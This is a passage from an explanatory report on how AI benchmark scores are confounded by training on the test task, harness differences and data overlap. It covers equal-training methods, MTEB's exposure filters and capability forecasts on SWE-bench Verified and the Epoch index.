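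Answer length explains part of GPT-5.5's fall from the top group to last place. The model gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons, and its accuracy result in those was −23.2, against +2.1 when its answer was longer. A prompt that asked for more detail might have helped it considerably, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that they did little to adapt their prompts to the general models. Length does not explain OpenEvidence's lead over Claude and Gemini, whose answers were about as long as its own.

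Neither study is strong enough to outweigh the other. The NYU Langone study was independent of the clinical tools' makers but used only 12 physicians and 100 unpublished questions. The other had more physicians and open data, but the winning company recruited and paid the judges. A reviewer of the NYU Langone study mentioned a third result, in which a specialised model very narrowly beat the best general one on the safety benchmark NOHARM.

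### What a hospital still needs to know

Comparing a medical model with its base model isolates the effect of the extra training. This helps a developer decide whether to pay for such training, and it can show when a model labelled as medical is no better than its base. It is much less useful for deciding which system to buy. BioMistral-7B beat its base model fairly often, but a hospital would have had little reason to choose it when much stronger general models existed. A product could also be excellent even if its medical fine-tuning did nothing, because it might search the literature well or make its sources easy to check.

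A test of finished products is closer to what the hospital needs, even though it doesn't show which component made the difference. Refusals, cost and speed matter to the hospital as well as accuracy. UpToDate's refusals could frustrate a busy doctor or prevent a bad answer, depending on the questions. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that language models in clinical harnesses were modestly more accurate than the plain models, but in some settings they used more than ten times as many tokens and took over twice as long.

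Better answers may not lead to better care, either. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher, told Spichak that there is too little evidence to claim that any of these systems improves patient outcomes. Rodman thinks this is the wrong standard for a reference work, because nobody expects one to change outcomes by itself. His argument is reasonable for a system used to look up a dose, but less so for one that advises on a difficult diagnosis.

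A hospital could learn more from running its own small trial than from either published ranking. It could collect questions its clinicians had asked both kinds of tool, run them through the current versions on the same day, and have specialists judge the answers without knowing their source. The general models should get a prompt written for clinicians, since the makers of the clinical products have already written one for theirs.

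## Equalising or disclosing what each model was trained on

Testing a medical model against its own base model holds nearly everything constant except the medical training. Most models on a leaderboard have no such counterpart, because each company chose its own design and data. An evaluator can still make unrelated models easier to compare by giving them all the same preparation before the test or by disclosing what preparation each one had.

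### The gap between older and newer models

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied how developers prepare models before testing. They call this preparation training on the test task, and developers can do it without seeing any test questions. Some add question-and-answer data to pretraining, the first phase, in which a model learns from general text. Stability AI rewrote some of its pretraining text to look more like question answering. Google and Meta chose the data mixtures for Gemma and Llama 3 by checking how candidates affected benchmark scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a more deliberate method, which scores documents by their similarity to benchmark examples and by default keeps only the best-matching tenth of the text.

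Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 open models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions about academic and professional subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The models had between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, and none had been later tuned as a chatbot. The researchers split them at November 2023, when developers' technical reports began to mention training on data relevant to the tests. Thirty-four models date from before that month, 20 from after it and two from the month itself.

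Newer models often train for longer, so a fair comparison has to allow for computing power. The researchers estimated each model's training compute C as six times its parameters times its training tokens, and fitted this equation:

score = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here r is the score from guessing, and c is the point at which scores begin to rise above r. Beyond that point, the score increases by α for each unit of log C. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average advantage of a newer model over an older one trained with the same compute.

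On MMLU that advantage was 7.3 percentage points, and on GSM8K it was 19.1. The researchers then trained all 56 models on the same task data. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. Afterwards the gap was about half a point on each benchmark and no longer statistically significant. Older models gained far more from the training, and some rose from chance-level scores to well above chance.

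"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" proposes fine-tuning every model on the same task-relevant data before comparing them, and likens this to altitude training. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, and the organisers responded by letting everyone train that way.

The adjustment also changed how whole families of models compared. As released, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models beat Meta's Llama 2 and the older Pythia models at the same compute, and no Pythia model did better than chance. After the same training, all three families followed much the same curve.

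### Choosing a letter and knowing the answer

The MMLU gap could mean that newer models have more knowledge, have memorised test questions, or are better at multiple choice. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues separated these explanations by changing the question format. In the usual MMLU format, the prompt lists four options and the model picks a letter. In a cloze format, the prompt omits the options, and the software checks which answer the model rates as the most likely continuation of the question.

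They applied both formats to MMLU and to two other benchmarks, HellaSwag, which tests common sense, and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI:

| Benchmark | Newer models' lead, cloze | Newer models' lead, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 points or less | 6.8 points |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.1 points or less | 12.0 points |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 points or less | 11.4 points |

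None of the cloze gaps was statistically significant. A model that had memorised MMLU's answers should have kept some of its lead in the cloze format, so the lack of significant gaps is good evidence that the newer models were mainly better at choosing the letter of the right answer. Training on the MMLU practice questions also removed the gaps on multiple-choice ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, which suggests that it matters more for practice material to match the test's format than its subject.

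The researchers also deliberately recreated the gap by training a copy of each older model on the task data and comparing the copies with the originals. The copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' real lead. Further training for both groups closed the gap again.

The GSM8K result is harder to interpret. No format trick would explain 19 points, and training on 600,000 mathematics problems can teach a model a good deal of actual mathematics. The experiment shows that an older model can catch up with that training, but a newer model that had already had it was still better at school mathematics when it was released.

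In a separate causal analysis, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimated how much of the newer models' advantage did not come from task training. For GSM8K, the estimate was 0.0 points with a standard error of 3.2, so a real advantage of up to about six points would be consistent with the result. The MMLU estimate was much more precise, at −0.4 points with a standard error of 0.9.

### Why sudden abilities appear at smaller scales

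On many benchmarks, small models score no better than chance, and scores start to rise only beyond a certain model size. Researchers call this emergence, and it worries forecasters because they can't predict it from tests on small models.

A simple explanation for the pattern on MMLU is the multiple-choice format. Suppose a small model has learned some of the answers but not how to match an answer to its letter. Small models often pick A whatever the question, and a model that always picks A scores about 25% however much it has learned. A larger model has learned the format from its pretraining text, so its score jumps to reflect knowledge that had been building up all along.

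If that is right, teaching small models the format should make the climb start earlier. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trained the older models on increasing numbers of practice questions and refitted the curve each time:

| Practice questions | Compute at which MMLU scores start to rise | Fit of a straight line (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² operations | 0.63 |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 0.80 |
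| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 0.91 |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.95 |

The starting point fell by a factor of 23, from about the scale of a 7-billion-parameter Pythia model to that of a 410-million-parameter one. The last column shows the share of variation in scores explained by a straight line against log compute. With enough practice, a steady rise replaced nearly all of the jump in scores.

Other researchers had attributed emergence to the scoring rule, because accuracy gives no credit for a near miss. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried the Brier score, which depends on the probability a model assigns to each option, but the jump on MMLU remained. Cloze questions produced a smoother curve, which again suggests that the question format was responsible.

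### Where the same practice was not enough

The researchers reused the models they had already trained on five harder benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Newer models' lead as released | After the same training |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 points | 2.4 points |
| BBH | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MATH, hardest level | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| MuSR | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 or less |

The remaining gaps on MMLU-Pro and MATH were statistically significant. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, but most of the practice questions had four, so the models had little practice answering with E or later letters. When the researchers cut each MMLU-Pro question to four options, the gap after training fell to 1.6 points and was no longer significant. The mathematics practice material contained much less of the equation formatting that MATH uses.

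These explanations are plausible, but they reveal a weakness in the method. If a gap remains after the training, an evaluator can say that the practice data did not fit the test well enough or that one group of models really is better, but cannot tell from the adjusted score which is true.

### Rankings that agree after equal training

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, turned the adjustment into a general procedure. They took 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters and 24 benchmarks that came with training questions. For each of the 1,464 pairings, they trained the model on the benchmark's own training questions, chose the best of several tuned versions using a validation set, and tested that version.

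They wanted to know whether the benchmarks would agree about which models were better. Their measure was Kendall's τ, which depends on how often two rankings put a pair of models in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

The average τ between two benchmarks was 0.52 when the researchers tested the models as released and 0.76 after equal training. Without ties, two benchmarks put a share of (1 + τ)/2 of model pairs in the same order, so equal training halved the share they disagreed about, on average, from 24% to 12%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

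The largest change came on NQ-Open, which asks factual questions and expects the model to write the answer. Some of the rankings, out of 61, were:

| Model | As released | After equal training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2 | 3 |
| Yi-9B | 7 | 23 |
| Pythia-12B | 23 | 33 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | 36 | 49 |
| Qwen2-7B | 40 | 10 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 50 | 14 |

Zhang and colleagues ordered the models in this ranking as closely to the ARC-Challenge ranking as the margins of error allowed, so differences of a few places mean little. But the original order put GPT-2, released in 2019, above Qwen models that were five years newer and several times larger. Brief training on practice questions cannot give a model most of the facts needed for a separate set of test questions, so the Qwen models had probably learned many of the answers already but had not been producing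 them in the form that NQ-Open accepts.

The agreement seems to reflect something the models had before the extra training, not a similarity that the training created. Zhang and colleagues checked this with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts ordinary text, using documents from 2025 that none of the models could have seen. For models without chatbot tuning, perplexity before any extra training predicted their rankings after it well, with an average τ of 0.78. For chatbot-tuned models the average was only 0.51, probably because that tuning makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text.

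The 0.76 probably makes the method look somewhat better than it is. Zhang and colleagues left out six benchmarks on which the training behaved oddly, for example because more than a fifth of the models did not improve. Leaving them out was sensible, since training that doesn't help models cannot equalise them, but it means the 0.76 describes only benchmarks on which the method works.

The study also found that, after equal training, a single underlying number per model explained 86% of the variation in scores across all the benchmarks, up from 70%. The underlying number rose with training compute. Zhang and colleagues regard the variety that equal training removed as an artifact of different preparation. But when buyers compare specialists and generalists, they are often paying for that different preparation, and equal training would hide it.

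### Practising without a training set

Many newer benchmarks have no training questions, so giving models equal training for them requires substitute data, and the choice of data can affect scores. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, trained one small mathematics model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four public collections. Its score on the benchmark MATH500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection.

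A proposed method needs one solved example. In the first stage, reinforcement learning on that example teaches the model the format. The second stage uses the test questions without their answers. The model answers each question 32 times, and the software treats the most common answer as correct and rewards the attempts that match it.

Changing the solved example moved the MATH500 score by less than one point. The correlation between models' rankings on GSM8K and on another mathematics benchmark, MathQA, rose from 0.58 to 0.91. Wang and Heckel's procedure was also faster than ordinary practice. For a small model on GSM8K, it took 6.6 times as long as the test alone, compared with 32 times for ordinary practice followed by the test.

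Wang and Heckel tested whether models trained on benchmark questions learn only those questions. They split MATH500 in half, trained models on one half and tested them on both. The models scored almost the same on the two halves, so they had learned something general about the task rather than the particular questions.

The second stage relies on voting, so it rewards a model's most common answer even when that answer is wrong. On a benchmark of hospital cases, a model that skipped the first stage ended up answering "appendicitis" 99.93% of the time and scored 25%. The solved example prevented this. Wang and Heckel do not recommend the method for writing code, because agreement between programs is poor evidence that they are correct.

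Wang and Heckel used their method to compare a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model with versions that other teams had tuned for reasoning. In those teams' own papers, the tuned versions scored 27 points higher than the original on average. Once all the models had been given the same training for the task, the lead almost disappeared. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task.

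Their results for a small Llama model are similar:

| Version | MATH500 score in the original paper | After equal practice |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.6% | 40.5% |
| Tuned for reasoning | 50.0% | 46.3% |

The tuned version did worse after practice, probably because Wang and Heckel's test conditions differed from those in the original paper. This drop accounts for only about 4 of the 44 points by which the gap shrank. The rest came from the untuned model's improvement. That model could almost certainly do some mathematics already, since one solved example and some unlabelled questions were enough to raise its score to 40.5%.

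The conclusion about reasoning is less certain. The practice was itself reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, much like the training several of the tuned models had already received. An untuned model catches up after similar training, so the gains are easy to reproduce, but they may still be gains in reasoning. Models trained on DeepSeek R1's written reasoning kept their lead after practice, so the method does not erase every difference.

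### What equal preparation cannot do

Tuning a model requires access to its weights, or at least a provider that sells tuning as a service. This rules out many of the commercial models at the top of current leaderboards. Zhang and colleagues reply that the providers are at fault, and that wider use of the method would give them a reason to allow tuning. That may be true, but for now evaluators cannot use the method to compare those models.

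Equalising training takes considerable compute, even for open models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used about 10,000 hours on high-end chips to train their 56 models and about 400 hours to test them. Zhang and colleagues argue that an evaluator could run fewer benchmarks, since rankings from different benchmarks agree much better once training is equalised.

The same training can also affect models differently. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' standard settings lowered the scores of the Qwen 2 models and four others. All were newer models, so using one setting for every model would have favoured the older group. The researchers trained these models more gently, then checked the result by giving every newer model its best setting on MMLU without changing the older models' settings. The newer models' lead moved from −0.5 points to +0.5, which is reassuring for this study. Other evaluators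 would have to repeat the check for each new set of models.

Equal training also assumes that additional practice eventually stops helping. If one model has already had a million practice questions and every model now gets another 100,000, the first model is still better prepared unless the extra million no longer matters. In their 2024 preprint, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues added that they would find it difficult to correct for private practice data that no evaluator can obtain.

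Even when everything works, the adjusted score measures something different from the original. Zhang (2026), in *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree*, explains that ordinary leaderboards show which models work best immediately, while train-before-test shows which tend to adapt best to new data. The second ranking suits a company choosing a model to tune on its own documents. It is no use to someone who will only type questions into a chatbot, because nobody will train the chatbot first.

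### How MTEB shows training exposure

Disclosing training data is much cheaper than equalising it and leaves the systems unchanged, but it depends on developers being willing to say what they trained on. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found that most language models have no public figures on how much their training data overlaps with the tests, and outsiders cannot measure the overlap because they do not have the data.

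The Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB) has gone further than most leaderboards. It ranks embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that software can find texts with similar meanings. It combines many datasets, some of which come with training examples that anyone may use. Models that have trained on these examples have an advantage.

Chung, Kerboua and colleagues (2025), in *Maintaining MTEB*, describe the measure that the leaderboard uses, a "zero-shot score":

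z = 1 − (benchmark datasets the model trained on) / (all datasets in the benchmark)

A model's z is the percentage of a benchmark's datasets that it did not train on. The model e5-mistral-7b-instruct has a z of 95% on the English benchmark, so it trained on about one dataset in twenty. It still performs well across the benchmark's tasks, which Chung and colleagues take as a sign that it generalises. They also plot average performance against z on the older English benchmark and report that the highest-ranking models reached their positions by training on benchmark tasks.

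They acknowledge that z is a coarse estimate. It gives a model trained on a hundred examples from a dataset the same penalty as one trained on all of them. It also doesn't account for training data that closely resembles a benchmark dataset but comes from somewhere else.

**Models with unknown training data.** The maintainers argued about these in January 2025, in a public discussion of the code change that introduced the filter, x-tabdeveloping (2025), *Zero shot*. One of them, Kenneth Enevoldsen, set out the options with three example models. The table shows what each setting would do with them:

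| Model | Strict filter | Soft filter | No filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published its data, trained on no benchmark dataset | shown | shown | shown |
| Commercial, training data unknown | hidden | shown with a warning | shown |
| Admits training on benchmark datasets | hidden | hidden | shown |

The maintainers made the soft filter the default. The contributor orionw had wanted to hide models with unknown training data, because showing them "continues to incentivize keeping data hidden". Enevoldsen worried that a strict filter would leave the leaderboard nearly empty and that readers would turn the filter off or go elsewhere.

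Both had a point, but the soft filter did have the flaw that orionw feared. A developer who disclosed training on one dataset out of twenty disappeared from the default view, while one who said nothing stayed on it with a warning sign. Users complained that this punished honesty. Chung and colleagues agreed that the filter was too restrictive and replaced it with a more graded approach that shows readers the exposure information as context for the scores.

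orionw also suggested that companies could simply certify that they had not trained on the benchmark, without revealing what they did use. This would ask less of them than full disclosure, though nobody could check it.

### One model before and after filtering

The embedding model bge-en-icl shows how much filtering can matter, because its developers trained it both on a full collection of data and on a restricted one. *Making Text Embedders Few-Shot Learners* (2024) reports these scores on the English benchmark's 56 datasets:

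| Type of task | Datasets | Full training data | Restricted training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | 11 | 57.5 | 42.6 |
| Classification | 12 | 88.6 | 75.5 |
| Retrieval | 15 | 61.7 | 59.6 |
| Similarity of sentences | 10 | 83.7 | 83.3 |
| Other | 8 | 66.3 | 65.1 |
| All | 56 | 71.2 | 64.7 |

The model had the best score on the leaderboard in August 2024 when it used the full training data and a few solved examples in the prompt. A filter that hides models trained on benchmark datasets would remove that entry. The restricted version, without examples in the prompt, scored level with or slightly below rivals such as LLM2Vec and GritLM. For a reader who wanted a model for unfamiliar tasks, the restricted results would therefore have replaced a clear winner with a group of models with similar scores.

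The restricted version was not trained on the classification and clustering tasks, and those two types account for 5.7 of the 6.6 points it lost. Having less training data overall would probably have lowered the scores more evenly, so most of the difference seems to come from training on the benchmark's own tasks. The restricted version was still trained on some other kinds of task, so a strict filter might hide that version too.

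Readers can't see this pattern in averages or in z, which reduces a model's exposure to one percentage. If a leaderboard marked which datasets each model had trained on, readers could ignore the model's scores on those datasets and compare the rest.

### Tests that developers cannot train on

Changing the test is another way to reduce the advantage. *MMTEB* (2025) introduced an English benchmark intended for zero-shot comparison. It ranks models similarly to the full version while using only 2% of the documents. But the benchmark's datasets are public, so developers can start training on related data as soon as the benchmark matters to them.

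Luke Merrick, who worked on the Arctic Embed models, argued in the January discussion that keeping the evaluation data private is the best protection. His team had found that some models that did well on the popular benchmark MIRACL were much less competitive on CLEF, a little-known benchmark they had not been trained on. *Introducing RTEB*, the announcement of a newer retrieval benchmark from MTEB, similarly explains that the benchmark was built because overlap between training and evaluation sources can inflate a score.

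RTEB includes private test sets, which are most useful for models whose developers will not describe their training data. If such a model scores much lower on the private tests than on the public ones, that is evidence that its developer prepared it for the public ones. ARC Prize makes the same check with its semi-private puzzles. Neither check detects training that raises scores on both sets.

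## Capability forecasts built on mixed scores

A forecaster needs scores from several years to see a trend. Over that time, harnesses, prompts and the effort that developers put into a benchmark change along with the models. If later systems are better prepared for the benchmark, the trend combines progress in the models with progress in preparing them.

### Two forecasts for one benchmark

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) made separate forecasts for plain and engineered agents, where an agent is a language model that can run commands and edit files until it finishes a task. One of its benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 reported problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the project's code and a description of the problem, and must change the code so that it passes tests the agent has not seen.

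Their method starts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. The site turns these choices into Elo ratings. The forecast then takes two steps:

1. Fit a straight line to the ratings of the models that led the field when they came out: Elo = a · date + b.
2. Fit an S-shaped curve that converts a rating into a benchmark score: score = σ(c · Elo + d), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

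Pimpale and colleagues compared six methods by predicting newer models' results from older ones, using 38 models and six other benchmarks. The Elo-based method had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for predicting scores directly from the date. One alternative was slightly more accurate but needed scores on many benchmarks, whereas nearly every leading model had an Elo rating. Some of the test periods were only two months long, so the comparison provides little evidence about accuracy a year ahead.

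The plain forecast used scores from 17 models run in one simple harness with a command line, Python and a file editor. The engineered forecast added scores from public leaderboards, where other teams had used more elaborate harnesses. The harness made a large difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% in the simple harness and 62.2% in the best public one.

| | Plain agents | Engineered agents |
|---|---|---|
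| Expected score in January 2026 | 54% | 87% |
| Expected date for a score of 90% | January 2028 | March 2026 |

A list of contributions in the same paper rounds the scores differently, to 55% and 85%.

Pooling plain and engineered scores in one fit weakens the engineered forecast. If newer models tended to have better harnesses, the curve would rise too steeply, because some of the gains would come from the harnesses rather than the models. Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge that the harness almost always differs from one leaderboard score to the next.

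### How the forecasts turned out

The best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9% by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). That month, the benchmark's maintainers ran current models with the same simple harness and prompt. Claude Opus 4.5 came first with 76.8%, according to Willison's *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (2026).

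| | Forecast for January 2026 | Best result, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agents | 54% | 76.8% |
| Engineered agents | 87% | 80.9% |
| Gap | 33 points | 4 points |

The plain forecast was 23 points too low, and the engineered forecast was 6 points too high. The engineered forecast was even closer to the plain agents' result than the plain forecast was. The tenth-best model in the simple harness scored 70.0%, so one exceptional model does not explain this.

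Reasoning models are the most likely explanation. Pimpale and colleagues warned that their method ignored these models and might therefore be too conservative. Elaborate harnesses had separate prompts for finding the bug, writing a test and trying again, but a reasoning model can do much of this without them. Similarly, o3 did not need the hand-written strategy that o1-ioi used for the informatics olympiad. The four-point gap is less certain because OpenAI does not describe the harness used for the 80.9% score. Developers may simply have stopped building elaborate harnesses for this benchmark.

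The dates follow the same pattern. Steel.dev's *SWE-bench Verified* tracker listed Claude Mythos at 93.9% by late May 2026, so the March forecast for 90% was roughly right. By September, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* listed Claude Opus 5 at 97% in a simple harness. Plain agents therefore passed 90% at least 16 months before the date forecast for them.

### Flawed problems and unusable fixes

OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 problems, choosing ones that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. It found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. For example, some tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, and others checked for features the description didn't include. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives a lower estimate of 5–10% for the whole benchmark, but the flawed problems OpenAI found already make up about 16% of it.

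An agent that solved every problem except those 82 would score about 84%. The 87% forecast was higher because it used a curve with an upper limit of 100%. An agent that scores 97% on all 500 problems must have passed at least 67 of the flawed ones.

Models may have passed some of those tasks from memory. OpenAI tested one of its own models and one each from Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce original fixes or exact problem details for some tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning mentioned a parameter from a later version of the software, which the hidden tests required but the task description did not. Some of the late rise in scores therefore probably reflects exposure to the benchmark, though nobody has measured how much.

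Passing the tests also doesn't guarantee that a fix is usable. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR asked four maintainers of the original projects to review 296 AI-written fixes without telling them the source. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes that the projects had adopted, so METR used that figure as a baseline to allow for inconsistent judgements. Even after this adjustment, they would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that passed the tests.

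On this adjusted scale, acceptance was 24 points below the automatic score. A constant gap would not change the trend, so forecasters need to know whether the gap is growing. METR found that acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic score, but with a standard error of 5.5. When it counted only models that had led the field at release, the difference was no longer significant. METR also notes that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, so better prompting might fix many of the rejected changes.

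### A trend that crosses two harnesses

In February 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, upgraded its SWE-bench harness and raised its token limits, and scores rose significantly. Epoch AI reran key models and now leaves the older results out of its default chart. Otherwise, readers could have mistaken the higher scores for a sudden advance in AI.

The size of such a mistake depends on the scale. Forecasts that use an S-shaped curve in effect measure progress in log-odds:

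log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the score as a fraction. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, and equal steps in ability produce equal steps in log-odds. ARC Prize's two results for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 make a useful example when compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in the Standard harness:

| Comparison | Scores | Log-odds | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harness for both | 7.8% to 62.7% | −2.5 to 0.5 | about 3.0 |
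| Standard harness, then Provider Adapter | 7.8% to 99.9% | −2.5 to 6.9 | about 9.4 |

The mixed comparison increases the measured rise by a factor of less than two in percentage points, but more than three in log-odds. If a forecaster expected the next generation of models to make the same log-odds gain on another benchmark, where the best score is 5%, a rise of 3.0 would take that score to 51%, while the mixed comparison's rise of 9.4 would take it to 99.8%.

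This illustrates the distortion and is not a model of ARC-AGI-3 scoring, which also takes the number of actions into account.

Part of the distortion comes from the scale, which greatly stretches differences near 100%. If the forecaster used Astra's 98.6% at maximum reasoning effort instead of its 99.9%, the mixed rise would fall from 9.4 to 6.7. A difference of 1.3 percentage points would change the estimate almost as much as the whole advance from Sol to Astra in the Standard harness.

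Subtracting a fixed amount for the better harness would not reliably solve the problem. The best public harness for Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised its SWE-bench Verified score by 1.2 in log-odds. Subtracting the same log-odds amount from the 80.9% score of February 2026 predicts 56% for a plain agent, but the best plain agent scored 76.8%. The effect of a harness had changed within a year, and detecting the change required a new run with a plain agent.

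### One ability number for every model

Forecasters also combine benchmarks, since a single one is often too easy within a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale with the equation

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the ability of model m, and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b. The slope α_b determines how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its ability. A computer searches for the values of all three that best reproduce 1,324 known scores. Two models can then be compared on one scale even if they have no benchmarks in common, as long as other models' scores link those benchmarks.

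The ability of the leading models rose by about 0.55 units a year. A straight line fitted in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated their ability over the following year because of reasoning models.

The method summarizes each model's ability as a single number, which describes a specialist poorly. Suppose four benchmarks all have difficulty 3 and slope 1. The best-fitting ability is then the one whose predicted score matches the model's average score on the four, if we ignore a small penalty that Ho and colleagues add to keep the estimates stable.

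| Invented system | Puzzle benchmark | Three other benchmarks | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model | 27% | 27% each | 2.0 |
| Same general model in a puzzle harness | 90% | 27% each | 2.7 |
| Specialist, tested only on puzzles | 90% | no scores | 5.2 |
| Same specialist, tested on everything | 90% | 0% each | 1.8 |

With one score, the specialist's ability is 3 + ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 5.2. The equation then predicts 90% on the other three benchmarks, where the specialist would score zero. The fit doesn't reveal this error, because one adjustable number can always match one score exactly. At 0.55 units a year, the specialist would appear nearly six years ahead of the general model.

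Testing the specialist on every benchmark lowers its estimated ability to 1.8, just below the general model's. This estimate is a fairer summary of its general ability, but it predicts a score of 22.5% on each of the four benchmarks, which is a poor prediction for all of them.

The second row shows a more realistic danger for a forecast. A general model with many scores gains 0.7 units, or more than a year of apparent progress, from a harness on one benchmark. With more benchmarks, one engineered score would have less effect.

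### How Epoch AI handles specialists

Ho and colleagues exclude models heavily optimised for one benchmark, as well as the many harnesses built specifically for SWE-bench Verified. Such systems seldom have scores on several benchmarks, so they do little to help place benchmarks on a common scale, and their estimated abilities could be unrepresentative. Ho and colleagues also exclude any model with three or fewer scores.

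Epoch AI uses a later version of the method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, after adjustments for guessing and known errors. Scores above 99.9% are also counted as 99.9%, which limits the effect of near-perfect scores on the scale.

Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks in the index, including ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 but not ARC-AGI-3. TRM has scores on only two of the 59, so it would not qualify for an index score. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model that does qualify may get a low score despite being very capable in its field.

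These rules work well against a system that can do only one thing, but less well against a general model whose developer has prepared it for several popular benchmarks. Epoch AI acknowledges that such preparation can inflate the index. It sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, which would make their models look closer to the commercial leaders than they are.

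Test conditions can also vary. Epoch AI takes each model's highest score on a benchmark across settings such as reasoning effort. For benchmarks it does not run itself, it has less detail about how the testers obtained the scores. An unnoticed change of harness could matter more on some benchmarks than on others. A model judged on one benchmark alone would gain about 13 index points by going from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 by doing the same on WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark with a shallower slope. For comparison, the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 is 20 points.

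### Tuned models as an early signal

Finetuned models can also improve a forecast. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) used them to predict when prompted models would begin to beat chance on a task. Prompted models' own scores are almost no help in predicting that point, but finetuning makes scores start rising in weaker models, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also found on MMLU.

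Snell and colleagues measured a model's progress by its pretraining loss L, which falls as the model gets better at predicting text. They described its score on a task as

score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

B is roughly the score from guessing, A is how steeply scores rise, and E is the loss at which they start to rise. The experiment then went as follows:

1. Take copies of a 3-billion-parameter model from different points in its training, when prompting alone still gave scores close to chance.
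2. Tune the copies on different amounts of practice data, D, and see how the starting point E moves.
3. Fit the curve E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C.
4. Extend the curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt, which gives the predicted starting point for untuned models.

They checked the predictions against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four benchmarks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the actual loss. They then removed the most advanced copies to see how early the method would have worked. To predict the start on MMLU and on GSM8K's school mathematics, it needed models trained with about a quarter of the necessary compute. On CommonsenseQA and CoLA, a test of grammar, it needed models trained with about half.

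A factor of four in compute may not give much warning. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls about sixfold a year, though their range is very wide. If training compute also doubles every nine months, a trend that Pimpale and colleagues cite, developers would cover that factor in about six months.

Snell and colleagues also tried a harder case, the programming benchmark APPS, on which no Llama 2 model scored above 0.16%. They predicted that scores would start to rise at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Checking this prediction would require a larger Llama 2 trained on the same data.

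The main test was retrospective too. The researchers already had the larger models' results and compared several curve shapes on the same four benchmarks, so a real forecast might be less accurate. They also caution that the method may not work for models with a different design or kind of training. Tuning on one task may help less with agents, which must combine many skills.

The fine-tuned models were useful because Snell and colleagues knew exactly how much fine-tuning each had received and could use this to estimate how a model would perform with none. A leaderboard entry labelled only "fine-tuned" doesn't include that amount, so it can't be used to make the same estimate.

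### When leaving specialists out makes a forecast too late

A forecast of when any AI system will manage a task has to include specialists, because a specialist may do it first. Pimpale and colleagues' plain forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 54% in January 2026, but a public agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already scored 62.2% when their paper appeared in February 2025. Using the plain forecast to predict the first score of 60% would have given a date at least 11 months too late.

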